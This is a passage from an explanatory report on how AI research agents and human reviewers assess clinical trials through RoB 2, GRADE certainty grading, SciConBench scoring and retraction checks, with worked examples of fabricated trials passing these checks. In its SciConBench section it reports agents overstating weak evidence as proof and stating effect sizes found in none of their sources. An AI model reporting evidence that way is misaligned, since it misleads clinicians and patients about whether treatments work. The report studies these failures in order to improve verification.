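| Rating for the domain | Low risk | Some concerns |

Trial B loses marks because its report doesn't mention whether the envelopes were opaque, and staff can read the allocation in a thin envelope by holding it up to the light. *RoBuster* uses a nearly identical case as an example of when to answer "no information".

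### Why an invented trial can score well

Trial D gets the better rating even though no participants were randomised. The assessor has applied RoB 2 correctly, because it is for judging whether a trial's reported methods would protect against bias, and trial D's reported methods would do so.

A forger can satisfy most of the other domains just as easily by claiming identical capsules and complete follow-up, and by choosing death as the outcome, which leaves little room for biased measurement.

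Two parts of the tool give an assessor some chance of noticing a problem. In domain 5, the assessor looks for an analysis plan that the researchers finalised before they saw the results, which usually means consulting a trial registry. A fabricated trial that was never registered would get "some concerns", but so would many genuine trials, and a forger can register a trial without running it. For question 1.3, Cochrane's guidance allows a "yes" when the groups are too similar for chance to explain, which can be a sign of invented data. Even then, a trial that reports proper concealment drops only to "some concerns".

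Rating fabricated trials as low risk of bias can do harm, because reviewers often repeat a meta-analysis using only the low-risk trials. Suppose honest trials A and B are rated "some concerns" for incomplete reporting, while honest trial C and fabricated trial D are rated "low risk". Pooling only C and D gives a risk ratio of 0.65 (interval 0.50 to 0.86), compared with 0.78 for all four trials and 0.99 for the three honest ones. The stricter analysis is further from the truth because trial D now has half the weight instead of about a quarter.

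### Do bias ratings track doubts about authenticity?

Researchers developing a tool to screen trials for trustworthiness had assessors run a long list of checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews, then record whether they doubted that each study was authentic. The assessors had some concerns about 25% of the trials and serious concerns about another 6%. The researchers then compared these doubts with the risk-of-bias ratings that the Cochrane reviewers had already published.

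They found no association between ratings and doubts in any domain except allocation concealment, where the association was reversed. Assessors doubted trials with low or unclear risk more often than trials with high risk (p = 0.01). This would be expected if forgers describe concealment well and honest researchers admit to doing it badly, but it could also be chance. The original tool has seven domains, so even if ratings and doubts were unrelated, there would be about a 7% chance of a p-value that low in at least one of them. It is safer to conclude that a good rating offered no reassurance than that one is suspicious.

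The comparison covered only the older tool, because only ten of the 50 reviews had used RoB 2. RoB 2 has stricter rules, but assessors still take most of their answers from the trial report, so there is little reason to expect a different result. The other weaknesses are more serious. The sample was small enough to miss a modest association. The assessors' doubts did not prove fabrication, and the researchers suspected that some assessors had misapplied the statistical checks. Such mistakes would make any real link between the two judgements harder to detect.

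### How far human assessors agree

Studies of AI treat human ratings as the answer key, and for RoB 2 the key is unreliable.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw percentage agreement can mislead when most cases have the same answer. *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) used 100 trials, 89 of which human reviewers had rated at low risk of selective reporting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched about 80% of the reviewers' ratings, less than the 89% it would have matched by answering "low" every time, and its kappa was close to zero.

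Minozzi and colleagues found that agreement among people giving overall RoB 2 ratings had a kappa of only 0.16. In a later study by the same group, agreement among four experts started at −0.15, slightly worse than chance, and reached 0.42 on the last 11 trials, after they had adopted detailed written instructions. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) includes both findings.

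Separate teams also rate the same trials differently. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had a three-person panel reassess 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses without seeing the original ratings. The panel gave the same overall rating as the original reviewers for 54% of the trials, and the weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.36. The panel rated 22% of the trials at high risk of bias, while the original reviewers rated 12% at high risk.

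Reviewers disagree partly because some give more benefit of the doubt than others. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that Cochrane reviewers had assumed proper concealment in a trial that didn't describe any. The reviewers reasoned that the experienced investigator and trial network running it had probably left out the details to save words. That is often a fair guess about honest researchers, but it would also have favoured Boldt and Poldermans, who were both well-established investigators.

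Assessors do not always agree on which passages contain the evidence for a risk-of-bias judgement. When two experts in the *RoBuster* project marked the passages that answered each signalling question, the overlap between their selections ranged from 0% to 90% across questions.

### How well AI systems match human ratings

Early results looked excellent. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) reports a test from late 2023 in which ChatGPT rated risk of bias correctly 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%, taking about a minute per trial. The test covered only 30 trials and used a modified version of the older risk-of-bias tool.

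A larger test on the older tool had weaker results. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoBBR, a benchmark built from more than 500 papers in 63 Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at choosing the risk level, and each was right in about 62% of cases.

Prompting helps in some domains but not others. In September and October 2025, Li and colleagues tested software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. They used it on the older tool with two small models, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini. The models matched human reviewers on 80% of trials for random sequence generation but on only 30% for missing outcome data, partly because dropout numbers often appear in flow diagrams, which the software had not converted to text.

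Three more studies tested AI on RoB 2 itself: *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026), and *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with the two RoB 2 studies already mentioned.

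| Study | Models | Tested | Trials | Agreement with human RoB 2 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | By August 2024 | 40 | 65% of domain ratings against Cochrane, 74% against the study's own reviewers |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | Winter 2024–25 | 29 | 73% and 76% of domain ratings in two runs, counting only low risk or not |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | March–May 2025 | 100 | Overall kappa 0.06 to 0.13 |
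| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | April–May 2025 | 50 | Overall kappa 0.23 with the panel, 0.14 with the original reviewers |
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | Ten, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Published September 2026 | 201 | 68% of domain ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The newest models in these studies are GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. Current models may do better, but their scores are limited because they measure agreement with human reviewers, who don't agree closely with each other. The studies used different trials, so the table doesn't show a trend, but a 2026 model scoring 68% where a 2024 model scored 65% suggests that scores are low partly because of the human judgments used as the answer key.

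Gandhi's team made the fairest comparison, because humans and the model rated the same 50 trials. The kappa was 0.36 between the two human teams (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.55) and 0.23 between ChatGPT o3 and the panel (0.00 to 0.43). The model was probably a little worse than a second human team, but 50 trials are too few to be sure. Nyrhi and colleagues put typical agreement between trained reviewers at 0.15 to 0.20, which is also not far above their models' scores.

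When ChatGPT o3 and the human reviewers disagreed, the model tended to be harsher. In Gandhi's test it rated 34% of trials at high risk, including seven that the original reviewers had rated at low risk. All four of Nyrhi's models also tended to be harsher, but they were poor at identifying the trials that humans had rated at high risk. ChatGPT o3 found 55% of these trials, and Gemini Flash 2.0 found 5%.

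A simpler tool may suit both human and AI assessors. Vidor and colleagues tried ROBUST-RCT, a 2025 tool with six core items, on nine trials. Three medical students using it agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49. Four AI models, tested in May 2025, agreed with the students' consensus at between 0.46 and 0.69 on Gwet's AC2. That statistic usually gives higher figures than kappa when most ratings fall into one category. Nine trials is a very small sample, and Vidor and colleagues note that better agreement need not mean better detection of bias.

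### Errors of rule and errors of judgement

AI models sometimes rate a domain in a way that doesn't follow from their own answers to the signalling questions. This error is easy to remove by applying RoB 2's rules to those answers instead of asking the model for a rating. Huang, Tang and colleagues had each model answer the questions and rate each domain directly, then compared its ratings with those the rules produced. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, the two matched in 88% of domains overall but in only 58% of cases in domain 2, which has an especially complicated rule. Only 45% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish.

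The paper overstates this as a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. Multiplying the match rates for the five domains gives about 47%, so ordinary errors account for nearly all of the inconsistency, and most of them occur in domain 2. When the researchers had a short program apply the rules in place of the model, agreement with the expert ratings rose from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61% to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46% to 67% for the weaker Llama 4 Maverick.

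Huang, Lai and colleagues had earlier reported a bigger improvement from the same step. In 20 trials assessed for the effect of sticking to the treatment, agreement on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90%. But human assessors had rated nearly all of them at high risk, so answering "high" every time would have done at least as well.

Errors of judgement are harder to fix. Lai and colleagues examined 74 disagreements between o3-mini-high and Cochrane reviewers. In 55 of them, the model had found the same facts but drawn a different conclusion. It often answered "some concerns" because a report lacked the words "allocation concealment", where human reviewers had inferred concealment from a phrase such as "centralized randomization". Li and colleagues saw a similarly literal reading of a trial that used "pre-labelled envelopes". Human reviewers had rated the risk of bias low. The model answered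 "unclear" because the report didn't say that the envelopes were sealed or opaque, and Li and colleagues agreed with the model.

The model's answer is a defensible reading of the rules, but it does not help guard against fabrication, because it favours anyone who knows which phrases to include. A forger can copy those phrases from any well-reported trial or ask a language model to write the methods section.

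Asking a model to quote its evidence makes its ratings easier to check, but a good quotation doesn't guarantee a good rating. In a separate test on the older tool, Huang, Tang and colleagues compared the passages that models quoted with those that experts quoted. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotation closely matched the experts', its rating was still wrong 19% of the time. In 36% of all cases, its rating was right but its quotation was not a close match. Huang, Tang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which seems too harsh because the *RoBuster* experts often chose different passages from each other.

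Even perfect agreement with human reviewers would not expose false trials. After Lai and colleagues tested their model, a journal retracted one of the 29 trials they had used, a 2017 comparison of drugs for retained placenta. Over two runs, the model had matched Cochrane's reviewers on nine of its ten domain ratings for that trial, and Lai and colleagues counted all nine as correct.

### What the check is still good for

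Most flawed trials are not fraudulent, and risk-of-bias assessment is designed to find their flaws. Many of the weak ivermectin trials, for example, might have passed trustworthiness screening because they really took place. Skipping risk-of-bias assessment because it misses fraud would expose an agent to bias in genuine trials, which is much more common than fraud.

The check also takes an agent little time. In the study by Huang, Lai and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, against 31.5 minutes for the human reviewers. An agent could therefore assess every trial that matters to its answer. The evidence favours having the model answer the signalling questions, with a quotation for each, and having a program apply the rating rules. Running the assessment twice would show which ratings are unstable. In Nyrhi's study, the kappa between two runs of the same model on RoB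 2 was only 0.34 to 0.52, so an agent that reports a single run may be giving ratings that a second run would change.

Agents should also follow up registration numbers. The models in Nyrhi's study failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even when they had found the right number and were prompted to look. The study used ordinary chat interfaces with no extra features switched on, so an agent that can open web pages ought to do better. A protocol is useful for domain 5, and it is one of the few things in a bias assessment that trialists cannot rewrite later without leaving a trace.

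The 95-trial comparison recommends checking trustworthiness before risk of bias, since rating a trial's methods is of little use if the trial may not have happened. An agent that reverses this order, or checks only for bias, should report "low risk of bias" as conditional, meaning that the methods were sound if the trial took place as described. This condition matters beyond the single trial because reviewers use these ratings in GRADE.

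## What does grading the certainty of evidence add?

A risk-of-bias rating covers one result of one trial. With GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), reviewers rate the pooled evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. They rate each outcome separately, as *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains, so the evidence in one review may be high certainty for pain and very low certainty for deaths.

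The certainty rating also determines how reviewers word their findings. In the standard phrasing set out in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it if certainty is low. At the lowest level, reviewers write that the effects are very uncertain. AI research agents usually have no grading step, so tying their wording to the strength of the evidence would be an improvement.

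By 2025 the instructions for GRADE had become hard to follow. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) blame out-of-date, poorly organised guidance that had built up over 20 years and many papers. They introduced Core GRADE, a version limited to the essentials, in a series of BMJ articles.

### How reviewers reach a rating

Under Core GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty, because people who receive a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways no analysis fully corrects. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each and sometimes by two.

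| Reason to rate down | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Trials at high risk of bias carry most of the weight |
| Inconsistency | Trials give different results for no known reason |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval crosses a threshold that matters |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished, for example because all the trials are small and industry funded them |

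Reviewers choose the threshold for judging imprecision. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say reviewers can ask either whether there is any effect or whether the effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. In their example, corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Reviewers would rate this evidence down for imprecision if they set the minimal important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if they set it at 5 or asked only whether there was any effect. An agent that reports a GRADE rating should therefore state its threshold.

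Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows them to add one level for a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels for one above 5 or below 0.2. They may also add a level if larger doses produce larger effects. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* lists these two reasons and a third from the original system, which is that all the plausible biases would strengthen confidence in the estimate. Large effects can justify a higher rating because differences between patients seldom produce them. That reasoning is reasonable for honest studies, but fabricated data can show an effect of any size.

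Grading certainty does not test whether the data are genuine. *Core GRADE 4* lists 14 sources of bias that reviewers might consider in a randomised trial, from poor concealment to stopping early, but fabrication is not among them. A fabricated randomised trial therefore starts at high certainty, like any other randomised trial.

### Grading the outlier

In the earlier worked example, three genuine trials of a useless treatment gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.99. Adding the fabricated trial D, with its risk ratio of 0.41, lowered it to 0.78 (interval 0.63 to 0.96).

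Inconsistency is the obvious reason to rate down the certainty of the evidence from these four trials. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to look at how far the trials' estimates differ and how much their intervals overlap, and to treat I² with caution. Trial D's interval (0.28 to 0.60) barely overlaps trial B's and doesn't overlap those of trials A and C. Most reviewers would lower the rating from high to moderate.

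An agent that followed the Core GRADE flow chart literally might not lower the rating, because the chart's rule is not to rate down when most trials lie on one side of the threshold, even if their results differ a lot. With a threshold of no effect, trials B and D fall on the side of benefit, trial C falls on the side of harm and trial A is exactly on the line. If trial A had found a risk ratio of 0.99 instead of 1.00, three of the four trials would favour the treatment, and the rating would stay high. That would defeat the purpose of the check, which in *Core GRADE 3* is mainly to catch disagreements that would change what doctors do.

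The certainty rating also depends on the statistical model. The random-effects interval for these trials, 0.50 to 1.24, includes 1, so reviewers who used it would probably take off another level for imprecision and rate the certainty as low.

Neither downgrade changes the estimate. Readers would still be told that the treatment "probably reduces" or "may reduce" the risk by about a fifth, when it has no effect.

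The risk-of-bias rules could even make the estimate worse. Under Core GRADE, reviewers sort trials into low and high risk of bias. If they again mark down honest trials A and B for incomplete reports, the low-risk trials, C and D, carry 55% of the weight and pool to 0.65, while the high-risk trials pool to 0.96. If two such groups differ substantially, Guyatt and colleagues advise using only the low-risk trials and not rating down for risk of bias. A test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.07, so reviewers could judge it substantial or not. Those who used only the low-risk trials would discard two honest trials and keep the fabricated one, although they would probably still lower the certainty rating by one level because C and D contradict each other.

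### When the false trial agrees with the honest ones

Inconsistency between trials can alert reviewers to a fabricated one only if its result differs noticeably from the others. If three genuine trials all suggest a modest benefit and somebody invents a larger trial with a similar result, checking for inconsistency won't reveal the fabrication.

| Trial | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio | Standard error | Share of weight |
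|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, honest | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 15% |
| F, honest | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 10% |
| G, honest | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 15% |
| H, fabricated | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 60% |

The honest trials give a pooled estimate of 0.86, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.10. Adding trial H barely changes the estimate, to 0.84, and I² is zero, but the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.97 and no longer includes 1. Reviewers asking whether there is any effect would have rated the honest evidence down to moderate certainty for imprecision. With trial H included, they have no reason to rate it down, so the rating rises to high and the wording of the conclusion changes from "probably reduces" to "reduces".

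The new wording would be correct if the treatment works, and it may well work, but nobody has gathered the evidence to show that. Researchers who believe the question is settled are also less likely to run the real trial needed to answer it.

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that certainty is highest when several studies show consistent effects. This makes sense for independent trials, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But a forged trial can also be consistent with earlier ones, because the forger can read them and copy their answer.

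How much trial H raises the rating depends on the threshold. If 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients die, the estimate from the honest trials alone is 14 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 32 fewer to 10 more. With trial H, the estimate is 16 fewer, with an interval from 28 fewer to 3 fewer.

| Smallest difference that counts | Certainty, honest trials only | Certainty with trial H |
|---|---|---|
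| Any effect at all | Moderate | High |
| 5 deaths per 1,000 | Low | Moderate |
| 10 deaths per 1,000 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 20 deaths per 1,000 | Moderate, for an unimportant effect | Moderate, for an unimportant effect |

In the second row, the honest interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so Core GRADE users would normally lower the certainty rating by two levels. (Reviewers might do the same in the first row if they regard 10 extra deaths as important.) A higher threshold removes the problem in this example, but only because even the inflated evidence is too imprecise to pass it.

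The rise can be larger if the honest trials have weaknesses. Suppose trials E, F and G are at high risk of bias. On their own, they lose one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, which leaves the rating at low. Now add trial H, which its author invented and wrote up to look low-risk. It carries 60% of the weight and agrees with the others. Guyatt and colleagues reason that if high-risk trials agree with substantial low-risk evidence, their flaws probably did little to distort the results, so reviewers should pool all the trials and not rate down for risk of bias. Adding H raises the rating from low to high.

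Trial H would have to report about 4,000 patients to be that precise, and a trial of that size might attract scrutiny. A smaller invented trial would be enough, since one that reported about 1,100 patients and a one-third reduction in deaths would bring the pooled result to 0.80 (interval 0.65 to 0.99), still with an I² of zero.

Something similar happened with Fujii's anti-nausea trials. The interval for droperidol against granisetron excluded 1 (no difference) when the retracted trials were included, but includes it without them. Reviewers asking only whether the drugs differed therefore had no reason to rate down the evidence for imprecision before the retractions.

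Grading would have been more useful for beta-blockers. Even with the DECREASE trials included, the interval for deaths included both a large benefit and a large harm, so reviewers following Core GRADE would have lowered the rating, probably by two levels for imprecision alone. "The effect on deaths is uncertain" would have been a much safer message than "no effect on deaths", even though nobody had yet identified the cause.

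*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the BMJ about Core GRADE, complains that people often use the system to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. The letter attributes this to misuse, but trial H gains credibility even when reviewers follow the rules.

### How SciConBench scores AI conclusions

An agent that finds a Cochrane review can copy its certainty rating. Reaching the right level of confidence from the trials alone is harder. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether agents can do this with SciConBench, a benchmark released in June 2026 and updated since. Its questions come from the objectives of more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the answer key.

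Their main test used 268 reviews published after the training cutoffs of all the original models. The agents could search the web, but software hid Cochrane's website, pages that mentioned Cochrane and search results newer than the review in question.

Language models then split each conclusion into single facts and compared the agent's facts with the review. Suppose the agent states *N* facts, of which the review supports *S* and contradicts *C*, and suppose the agent's answer covers *K* of the *M* facts in the reviewers' conclusion. The scores are

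$$P = \frac{S}{N}\left(1 - \frac{C}{N}\right), \qquad R = \frac{K}{M}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. For example, an agent might state 30 facts, of which the review supports 13, contradicts 2 and doesn't address 15. Its precision is 0.40. If it also covers 3 of the reviewers' 10 facts, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is 0.34.

That is about what the best of the eight original systems achieved.

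| System | Reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 268 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 268 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 268 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 185 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 180 | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 185 | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.299 |

The last three systems come from the September 2026 update, which used reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol's score is therefore not directly comparable with o3-deep-research's, and the newer models' training data may include some of the reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored clearly higher than the six other models in the update. Those six scored between 0.299 and 0.324, about the same as GPT-5.1 on the earlier set. Several labs have released newer models since, and the SciConBench dashboard adds the latest model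 from each of seven labs every month.

The reviews contradicted only 6% of the facts that o3-deep-research stated. They neither supported nor contradicted another 49%, some of which may well be true, so an F1 of 0.34 does not mean that two thirds of an agent's statements are false. Even so, 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contradicted the reviews at least once, and a single contradiction is serious if it concerns whether a treatment works.

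It is also unclear what a good human score would be. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring method works, but not that a second team of experts would do as well. Two doctors who checked samples of the scoring agreed on 69% of the labels used for precision (kappa 0.52).

As in the risk-of-bias studies, agreement with Cochrane doesn't measure how well an agent spots false trials. If the Cochrane reviewers pooled a fabricated trial without noticing, an agent would score lower for discounting it.

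### Where the agents go wrong on certainty

F1 mixes statements about certainty with everything else, so it doesn't show how often agents get certainty wrong. To look at that, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs and found failures in synthesis in 18 of them, meaning that the agent mishandled evidence it already had. Some agents turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, in some cases after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only 6 of the 20 logs had failures in finding or choosing sources.

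The count of 18 covers every kind of synthesis failure, so it isn't the rate of overstated certainty. Twenty logs is a small sample, and Jung and colleagues don't say which models produced the failures. But the main scores also suggest that access to evidence is not the main limitation. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 when it could search with the reviews blocked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory and 0.297 with search.

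A separate reading of 30 conclusions found that agents both overstated and understated the certainty of evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The Cochrane review rated the evidence as low to very low certainty and called the diet's effect on major outcomes such as heart attacks inconclusive. In other conclusions, agents described moderate- or high-certainty findings as weak.

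One of the examples looks less clear-cut. On surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research reported that large trials and meta-analyses had found "no statistically significant improvement" in survival or recovery, while the review concluded that surgery "may" improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But "may" is GRADE's wording for low certainty, and an estimate can favour surgery without being statistically significant. The agent's mistake may have been to report a significance test where the reviewers reported an estimate and their confidence in it. Teaching agents the GRADE vocabulary might prevent some such errors.

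Agents that can read the reviews still make mistakes. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, scored 0.522 with nothing blocked, and 51% of its conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review at least once. Google's AI Overviews scored 0.384, and 56% of its conclusions contradicted the review at least once.

### Does it help to prompt models about evidence quality?

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, May 2025), gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, so they didn't have to search for evidence. The models received the full text where it was freely available and the abstract otherwise. They answered 284 questions comparing an outcome under two treatments, choosing from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". DeepSeek V3 did best, at 62%, followed by GPT-4.1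 at 60%. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

Every model did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and the better models often chose "no difference" instead. The two answers are easy to confuse, but "no difference" is a finding, while "uncertain effect" means the treatment could still help or harm the patient.

In one case, the only evidence was a school trial that compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem, although it had the full text. Each problem falls under one of GRADE's five reasons for rating down certainty, so a model that worked through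 the list would have had a better chance of noticing them.

The models' accuracy also rose with the reviewers' GRADE rating. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak evidence. This is plausible, but the models also tended to avoid the answer "uncertain effect", and most questions where that answer was correct had low or very low certainty, so the study doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

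Another result is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did. But Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether a study agreed, by giving it only that study and asking it the question. A study the model misread would therefore count as disagreeing.

Polzak and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to summarise each study's design and population, assign the study a level of evidence from a table, and answer the question from its summaries. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

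This was not a test of GRADE. The table ranked study designs, with reviews of randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, so it could barely distinguish between the trials in a typical Cochrane review. The prompt didn't ask the model to consider inconsistency across studies, or to choose "uncertain effect" when the evidence was weak. The model also had to answer from its own summaries, which may have left out details it needed. The result is good evidence against adding a generic instruction to consider evidence quality, but weak evidence against a structured assessment.

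### What automated GRADE would involve

Neither study had a model assign a GRADE rating, so neither measures how well models would grade evidence. A direct test would give models the trials from published reviews, have them judge each of the five reasons separately, and compare their judgements and final ratings with the reviewers'.

Some of the work needs no language model. Once someone has chosen a threshold, a program can check whether the interval crosses it. It can also add up the weight of the high-risk trials and turn the final rating into standard wording. Standard wording would prevent an agent from describing low-certainty evidence as proof, provided the agent doesn't rewrite it afterwards. In the risk-of-bias studies, AI ratings were more accurate when a program applied the rules, and it would make sense to divide the work the same way here.

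Other steps require judging how large a difference patients would care about, whether the trials' patients resemble those in the question, and whether a subgroup explains conflicting results. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that human GRADE users have struggled to decide whether to lower a rating by one level or two for imprecision. An agent should therefore show its reason for each downgrade, so that a reader can disagree with one step without rejecting the whole rating.

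An agent could also use the rating to decide which trials to investigate, by repeating the grading with each trial left out in turn. In the second worked example, with a threshold of no effect, leaving out trial E, F or G keeps the rating at high, but leaving out trial H lowers it to moderate. The high rating therefore depends on trial H, so the agent should check that trial first, starting with whether a journal has retracted it. This doesn't show that trial H is false, because an honest trial of the same size would have the same influence.

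## How much would checking for retractions catch?

An agent can look up whether a journal has retracted a trial without judging the trial itself, so checking for retractions takes the least work of the four checks. But the agent can find only the notices that journals have already published.

### How a journal retracts a paper

A retraction can start when a reader notices impossible numbers, an author finds a mistake, or a university opens an inquiry. The journal's editor then decides whether to retract. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues found that journals had initiated 85% of the 1,330 trial retractions and the trials' own authors 9%.

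The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, revised its guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* lists some grounds for retraction, including unverifiable authorship and fraud by paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers. COPE says editors should publish the notice as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, even if the authors' university hasn't finished investigating, but it sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many problematic papers, told the site that a notice can take many months to appear after a journal decides to retract.

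An expression of concern is meant to fill this gap. COPE recommends one when doubts are substantial and credible but the editor can't yet tell whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction, especially if the inquiry will take several months. The notice may lead to a retraction, a correction or no change, or it may stay in place permanently.

Retracted papers usually remain available, and many copies aren't marked as retracted. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only 39% of retracted emergency medicine papers had a retraction watermark. An agent that reads a retracted paper carefully may therefore find no sign of the retraction.

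### Where to find a paper's status

The fullest public record of retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which the news site of the same name built. Crossref, the organisation where publishers register their papers, acquired it in September 2023 and made it free. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, staff collect retractions from publishers' websites, scholarly databases and readers, and update the file every working day. The database also includes expressions of concern and corrections, though less completely.

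Checking only one database can miss many retractions. When Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database, Crossref held about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch about 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they had around 50,000, so about 7,000 of Crossref's retractions, or half, were missing from Retraction Watch. Crossref's search service now returns both sets. PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, also marks retracted papers, but Bakker and colleagues counted only 13,000 there when Retraction Watch had over 36,000.

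Agents often search OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, which has its own retraction flag. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked up 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex and found the flag on 392. Gracia drew the sample from the Retraction Watch database, which OpenAlex has been importing since December 2023, so the result shows that OpenAlex copies that database well, but not whether the database is complete. The first import also had errors. In *Retractions data update*, Portenoy (2024) warned users that until March 2024, OpenAlex had marked some papers as retracted by mistake.

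### A lookup in six steps

An ordinary program can do most of the work, with the language model stepping in only to read notices.

1. Find the paper's DOI, the permanent code under which its publisher registered it, and its PubMed number.
2. Search the Retraction Watch file for both numbers, then check Crossref and PubMed for notices that the file lacks.
3. Keep every kind of notice, including expressions of concern, and go by the latest one.
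4. Open the notice, confirm that it concerns this paper, and record the reason.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each trial in any meta-analysis that the answer relies on.
6. Run the whole lookup again just before delivering the report, and state the date.

Step 1 needs care because titles are unreliable. When Thelwall's team merged two lists of retractions for a study of ChatGPT, they found the same paper under different titles because the databases handled Greek letters and hyphens differently. Some journals also publish the retraction notice as a separate document with its own DOI. In Crossref's example, the field that records the retraction is in the notice's record and contains the retracted paper's DOI, so an agent that looks for this field only in the trial's own record could miss the retraction. The downloadable file avoids this problem because it has a column for the original paper's DOI.

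Step 3 matters because a retraction is not always final. The file also lists reinstatements, and some journals replace a retracted paper with a corrected version, which an agent may be able to use.

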